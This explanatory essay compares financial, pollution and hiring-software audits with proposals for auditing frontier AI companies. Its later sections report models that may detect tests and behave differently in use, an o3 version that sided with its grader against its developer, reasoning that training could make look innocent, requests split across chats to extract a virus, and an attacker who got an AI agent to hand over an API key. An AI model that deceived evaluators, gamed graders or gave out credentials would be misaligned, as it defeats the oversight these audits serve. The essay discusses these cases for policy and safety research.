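George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved as much as the latest rates suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been about 17% in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued. A fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the SEC had by then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private. The four firms' reports all had the same date in 2025 but were dated up to nine weeks apart in 2026. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings after firms objected, but acknowledges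 that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Other figures from the PCAOB are mixed. It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). But its inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The inspectors were evidently not lenient with everyone, though Kramer's suspicion concerns only the largest and most influential firms.

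*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body would need protection from the government as well as from the firms it inspects, because a government that wants a lenient inspector can replace its board and cut its budget without changing the law.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 2002, three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to go further and require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues mention this episode in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) and say they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They tested such a reform in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

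Since 1996 a court order had required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to have a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

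The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 240 plants to a control group that continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

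Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit, but the recheckers found that only 56% did. The rate of false passes was therefore 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the group with assigned auditors. For fine particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the control auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the recheckers' readings. The control auditors seem to have preferred numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

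Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 in the second year. These firms were less likely to report that a plant met the limit when the researchers had assigned them to it than when the plant had hired them, so better auditors in the treatment group could not explain the difference.

Pollution also fell at the plants with assigned auditors. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they believe those readings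 are genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, perhaps because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over the limit. More honest audits thus reduced pollution where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. An AI company might likewise ignore an honest report if nobody could act on it.

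The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee, the rechecks and the accuracy bonus. It therefore does not prove that payment by the auditee corrupts audits. The researchers had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that some parts would probably fail without the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could simply keep the extra money, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. There is weaker evidence about the bonus and the rechecks individually. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no similar jump among the control plants. Auditors of control plants also became more accurate after a recheck at one of their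 clients.

When Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, plants continued to pay their auditors. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, says academic experts recheck the auditors' work under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the trial version produced benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300. They warned that the effects might fade, for example if recheckers began colluding with auditors.

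### Who could pay for audits of AI

AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from the companies they evaluate. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that assessors who hope to test a company's next model may feel pressure to soften their findings on the current one. It discusses several alternatives to having the audited company pay, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence about how well they work.

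One alternative is for all large developers to pay into a pool. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pool in which the companies that pay do not choose the evaluator, and cite as models the PCAOB and the fees that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines. Taxpayers would pay nothing, and evaluators would not have to please the particular company they were testing. Even a small levy could pay for many more evaluators than exist today. But frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, and they could lobby the pool's managers together. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its evaluation could stop paying.

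If public money funded the evaluators, the companies would have no part in paying them. A government could also fund work that no company wants, such as testing a model whose developer has refused to cooperate. But legislators can cut a budget, sometimes because the evaluators have annoyed somebody powerful, and governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. A levy does not fully protect evaluators from political pressure either, as the cuts at the PCAOB show.

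Insurers have a different motive, because an insurer that must pay for a company's accidents loses money when an auditor is too lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore considers insurers natural customers for honest audits. This should work best for harms that are fairly common and that courts make companies pay for, such as faulty advice that costs a customer money. However, insurers have little experience of larger AI accidents, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer also has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that costs ten times the policy limit and one that costs a hundred times the limit, since it pays the same for both. Companies might also look for the insurer with the least demanding auditor.

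A regulator could instead assign the auditors, whoever pays them. South Korea does this for company accounts. Under a system introduced in 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* finds that appointment is associated with better reporting, measured by how much companies smooth out their profits from year to year. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because companies with appointed auditors may differ in other ways. It is still useful because little research existed on whether auditors have a conflict of interest when clients hire them, as Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) noted in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*

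Korean companies have complained about the cost. Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* cites a survey in which the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2022. Korea also introduced standard audit hours and stricter rules on internal controls in that period, so appointment probably accounts for only part of the increase. But a company that cannot refuse its auditor has little power to bargain over the fee, a problem Gujarat avoided by fixing the price.

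The shortage of qualified evaluators would make assignment harder for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier models. Many of these organizations specialize further. SecureBio, for example, studies biological risks, and Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI systems. A random draw could easily assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A regulator could draw separately within each speciality, but might then find only one or two candidates. Assignments would also need to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms wherever auditors need time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's systems are at least as hard to learn.

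The best starting point is probably the whole Gujarat package. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, a public body would assign evaluators at a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. No other arrangement has been tested in a randomized trial, although that trial involved factories. Adopting only the most convenient part, such as a pool of evaluators that companies could still choose from, would leave evaluators with a reason to be lenient.

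### What accounting has and AI lacks

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because the auditor and the rechecker measured the same thing in the same way. The limit for fine particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a competent technician could repeat the measurement. AI evaluators seldom have such a limit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they use different scoring rules and different assumptions about what could go wrong, and often do not write down what would count as a pass. They usually work under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each company. Several evaluation organizations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to develop common standards, but its first statement is far from a set of accounting rules. The bicycle maker's auditor could insist on the $100,000 loss because a rule required it, whereas an AI evaluator who thinks a safeguard is too weak often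 has only a professional opinion to set against the company's.

Accountants also have a common unit, money, so they can add up bicycles, debts and patents and decide whether an error of $100,000 matters. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model. An evaluator cannot add a score on a hacking test to a score for deception, or set a threshold for significant errors comparable to 5% of profit.

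Sampling is also less reliable for AI models than for company accounts. If an auditor checks 60 invoices and misses a false one among the thousands left, the total is usually still about right. An evaluator who tests a model on 60 dangerous requests may miss the one that would have succeeded, and that request may matter more than all the others combined.

AI tests are also hard to repeat. Small differences in how evaluators set up a test can change the result a lot, and companies sometimes update a model while outsiders are testing it. In Gujarat, a large gap between two readings was good evidence that the first auditor had cheated or been careless, but a similar gap between two AI evaluations might only mean that the second team worded its questions differently. An accuracy bonus would be unfair until evaluators can agree on a procedure and test the same version of a model.

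Finally, accountants belong to a profession. They pass examinations, hold licences that they can lose, and follow rules that put their duty to the public before their duty to the client. The law also secures their position by requiring a public company to have an auditor and to show that auditor its books. AI auditors have little of this, and people still disagree about who should accredit them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that they lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats. Belonging to a profession doesn't guarantee honesty, since Andersen's staff had all the same qualifications and legal backing. But it gives an auditor who wants to resist a client rules to cite and colleagues who would have to give the same answer.

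Some checks on AI companies don't need any of these things to be complete. Auditors already examine ordinary computer security at several AI companies against established standards. They could also verify simple facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it describes in a system card, whether it left out any bad results, and whether it released the model it tested.

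## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an outsider audit it every year and to publish the results. No government had previously required such audits of commercial AI. Most of this software is much simpler than a frontier model, and the law defines the calculation its auditors must perform, while evaluators of frontier models usually have no defined calculation. But the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and few have published an audit.

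Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives two examples of hiring software going wrong. A tutoring company settled a federal claim that its program automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A reporter who tried an AI interview app scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English after answering every question in German.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers programs that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A program counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other evidence.

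Two banks can buy the same program for scoring résumés and have only one of them need an audit. A bank needs one if it gives the score 50% of the weight in its decision and a written test and an interview 25% each, but not if it gives the score 30% and the test and interview 35% each.

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the program, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The law does not require auditors to have any particular training, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

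Before using the program, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary gives the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants and the results. At least ten business days before using the program, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and what it will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

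An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. In 2022 the department proposed a $375 penalty for a first violation, in the same notice that proposed $1,500 for a restaurant's first offence of selling foie gras.

### The impact ratio

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the program selects 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 120 of 800 female applicants, the selection rates are 20% and 15%. The impact ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75.

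Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has an adverse impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. A ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold, and the program would have had to select eight more women to reach 0.8.

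The federal agency that uses the guideline calls it a rule of thumb, and in small groups the result can depend on chance. In one of the city's own examples, the program selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Partly for this reason, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

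Some programs give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the passing score. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of men's rate.

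Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The department's guidance says the law does not require any specific action after a bad result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the program. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit. This gives an employer with a bad result a reason to hide it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

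### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

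| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. They also don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may use it in a way the rules don't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, kept an audit private, been waiting for an auditor, or never heard of the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

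There is some evidence that employers held back bad results. Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8. But auditors told the same research group that many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown two ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it stopped using the program in New York.

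The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. That reduces bias from software, but nobody knows whether the people who now read the applications are any fairer, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

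The larger problem was that in 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered the rest. Suppose the program selected 40 of the 100 applicants who said they were women, and another 50 applicants gave no sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, instead of 40%. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for every group with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the applicants who gave no answer resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

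Readers may also learn little from an audit about the employer that posted it. The rules let a vendor combine data from many customers, who may set different cut-off scores. When real data is scarce, auditors may use test data, and the city set no requirements for that data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can reveal nothing about the program.

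Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems to questions the rules leave open, including how the auditor gets access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city specified the calculations in detail but left most other decisions to the auditor.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how the department had enforced the law during its first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence,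 the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations. But all 32 companies had published something, so the comparison leaves out any employer that ignored the law altogether. The department didn't use the workbook it had written for such reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

The department relied mostly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have brought in many complaints, because applicants rarely know that a program has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

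Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a seller of bias audits, report the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix its handling of complaints, consult the technology office, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all 17 potential violations.

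### Audit-washing

Critics call weak audits "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is following norms and laws. Its example is HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Outsiders questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

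New York's law ended that kind of secrecy among employers that obey it, but it still allows plenty of audit-washing. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared programs had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no case in which it had failed one. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

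No audit under this law could support such a claim. The law doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, so an audit could have missed the tutoring company's rejection of older applicants. It also doesn't require them to test whether the program can identify good candidates. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large group, and an app that cannot tell German from English might too.

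Defenders of the law can reply that a weak first law is something to build on. The German Marshall Fund recounts that auditing standards and an organized accounting profession developed only after English law first required audits of company accounts in the mid-nineteenth century. New York's law has likewise created paying work for auditors and a public record of their mistakes, without which Gerchick and colleagues could not have written their criticism. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drew on audits under the law to advise other cities and states on writing better laws.

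The accounting precedent is not entirely reassuring, since the United States did not require audits of public companies until after the crash of 1929 and did not pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act until after the Enron scandal. But some fixes to Local Law 144 would be simple. Wright and colleagues propose covering any program that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using the program, and having the city publish all the audits in one place. With both changes, a missing audit would be a violation that officials could find by checking the city's records.

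Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give the audit consequences, but it should probably come after the other two repairs. As long as employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a minimum would give those with bad results another reason to decide that it doesn't. A law on frontier AI would have the same weakness if it covered only the models their developers judged dangerous.

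### Changes in 2026

The city has become more willing to enforce its laws. Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in the year. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that the department has more money and staff, and that they should expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called for further rules on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city was moving from warnings about AI to a strategy for regulating its effects on workers and consumers.

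The federal government has moved the other way. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. Disparate impact is the unintended disadvantage that the four-fifths rule is meant to detect. If federal agencies follow the memo's view, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but less reason to fix the software that produced it. Applicants would then have to depend more on state and city law.

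The department's new staff can check the posted audits properly and make sure that complaints reach the department. Employers that have posted nothing will be harder to investigate. To show that one of them needed an audit, an investigator has to establish how much weight its recruiters gave the software's score, and the evidence for that is inside the company.

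## A proposal for graded audits of AI companies, and the access each grade needs

Much of the evidence about a frontier model's safety is inside the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors see that evidence and grading each audit so that readers know how far to trust it. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, wrote the paper with 47 co-authors. It set out the programme of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new nonprofit that Brundage runs. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models and would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits. These co-authors know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in whether the proposal is adopted.

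### What would count as an audit

Under the proposal, an auditor verifies what the company says about its own safety and security, and also compares its systems and practices with outside standards, such as laws and industry best practice. Without that comparison, a company could pass by claiming very little, for example only that it thought about safety before a release.

The audit covers the whole company because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways to make one. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards while the company's staff use a more capable version with few. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently. A model may refuse to write a computer virus but write each part of one when a program splits the work across several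 chats. The company may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and its management. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this wider scope. It notes that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that much depends on whether the company monitors every copy in use.

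### Four levels of assurance

Accountants give "reasonable assurance" after a full audit and "limited assurance" after a lighter review. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades for audits of AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, including the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
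| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test records, safety documents, past incidents, and staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, including its weights and training data; any decision or process; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, and company sites at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

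A company might run ten tests of whether its new model can break into computer networks and publish only the seven with reassuring results. It might also be secretly training a second, stronger model.

An AAL-1 auditor runs its own hacking tests for three weeks. If it finds nothing, it can report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. That result is useful, and the tests might have exposed a dangerous ability the company had overlooked. But the auditor largely relies on the company's word for everything else, and would probably miss both secrets.

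At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads samples of the records, so it has a good chance of noticing the three missing results. It also checks that the model it tested is the one the public uses. It could then say whether the company followed its own rules for this release. The auditor would probably miss the second model, because it sees only samples and assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

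An AAL-3 auditor could find the second model by tracking how the company uses its chips. The records would show thousands of them working for weeks on no declared project. The auditor could eventually state that no secret training run had exceeded an agreed size. To hide such a run, the company would have to tamper with the monitoring or conspire with others. At this level, the paper also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

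At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat wherever it can. Several teams work independently, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. The standard comes from arms control, and the paper suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might need it. Even these auditors could miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

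The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. According to its January 2026 assessment, AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 would probably be achievable by mid-2026, and the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

A high level means only that the auditor is confident in the conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. According to the paper, some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit at all, so companies could use one for audit-washing. Whoever eventually accredits auditors should forbid companies from mentioning an audit without stating its level.

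### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The simplest way is to ask it to try on a copy of one. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have broken in. So evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no training to refuse. If that version breaks in, the hospital's protection depends on safeguards that somebody may find a way around.

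If the helpful-only version fails, it may lack the skill or may not be trying. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. The full text might show an evaluator that the model suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that a deceptive model could behave well in tests and differently in use. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, so evaluators want access to its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If they can find a pattern that occurs when the model suspects a test, they can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse.

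Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training. The evaluator could train the model on a few hundred solved hacking exercises and have it try the hospital network again. If the model now gets in easily, it probably had most of the skill already, and someone who stole the weights could bring out that skill with similar training. If it still fails, that is stronger evidence than the first failure that the model lacks the skill.

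Earlier versions of a model can show how a tendency developed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, and an earlier version did so 40% of the time. Apollo worries more that a bad tendency could peak in the middle of training and no longer be visible by the end. It also wants outsiders to review the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer may have a good excuse each time it trains away reasoning that looks bad, but doing this repeatedly could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it does. Apollo hopes to carry out such reviews itself,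 and argues that they would not delay a release, since they can run alongside training.

Internal documents show what the company knew and when. A release checklist might show that managers approved the model on Monday, before the hacking test finished on Wednesday. Interviews show whether the documents reflect real practice. An engineer might mention, for example, that the team always fills in the checklist afterwards. But people can misremember or protect their colleagues, so an auditor would want to compare what they say with the records.

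*Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators often get little information or time. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

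### The companies' case for narrower checks

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues for "fit-for-purpose" assessments, which a developer arranges when an outsider has something to add. The outsider might confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply missing expertise, for example in biological weapons. Confirming a test can include both rerunning it and checking what it measures, such as whether questions about dangerous germs test the ability to make a weapon or only a good knowledge of microbiology.

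The Forum argues against routine deep audits mainly on practical grounds. A company's own staff know its systems best, and few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work. Repeating all of a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and some tests would expose trade secrets. A model far from any dangerous threshold may therefore need only a targeted check, while one close to a threshold might also justify independent testing.

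Matching the depth of the check to the danger is sensible, and the assurance levels are based on the same idea. With only a few hundred specialists available, examining every model in depth would waste their time. The weakness is that the developer chooses the timing and depth, much as New York's employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them. A company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will order the lightest check when a thorough one is needed. A fixed rule could avoid this, for example by requiring a deeper audit of any model clearly more capable than the last one auditors examined. The Forum's report also covers tests of models but not broader auditing, so it doesn't address poorly secured weights.

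### Keeping both sides' secrets

Evaluators, like developers, fear leaks, chiefly of their test questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance. With a safety test, the model might learn to refuse the requests on the test and still answer similar ones.

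*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Such leaks can be accidental, because an evaluator who uses a company's API sends it every question in readable form. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

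One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the hardware. It also issues a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, and the manufacturer's certificate proves that the signature came from a genuine chip. Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. If it does, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The software runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and shuts down.

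The developer's code for running the model may also contain trade secrets, so the evaluator cannot inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden parts to a list of approved operations, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without knowing what the code does.

Google, AVERI and several partners tried this in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety tests, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five sample questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. According to MINT Research, the main burden was the staff time spent on legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave Google its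 results in confidence and published no score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code stayed hidden without being restricted to approved operations, and that AVERI knew and accepted this. The test ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. A more suspicious evaluator would want another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's computers with its weights.

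An auditor can run a test in an enclave but cannot use one to interview an engineer, so secrecy in much of an audit depends on the auditor's own habits. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the people evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them that a meeting name on a room's booking screen, or a bet on a prediction market, can reveal a secret.

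Even so, attackers reached some of METR's systems in 2026. In an August security update, METR (2026) reports that a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server in March. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an AI agent running there for its key to a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and its own tests were so large that the extra use did not stand out. The key worked only for models that were already public.

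The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a search tool with a bug that gave access to unpublished data. The tool's database wasn't supposed to contain anything sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly included output from restricted models. The attackers tried the tool in passing, and METR found no sign that they noticed the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug to METR, which has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

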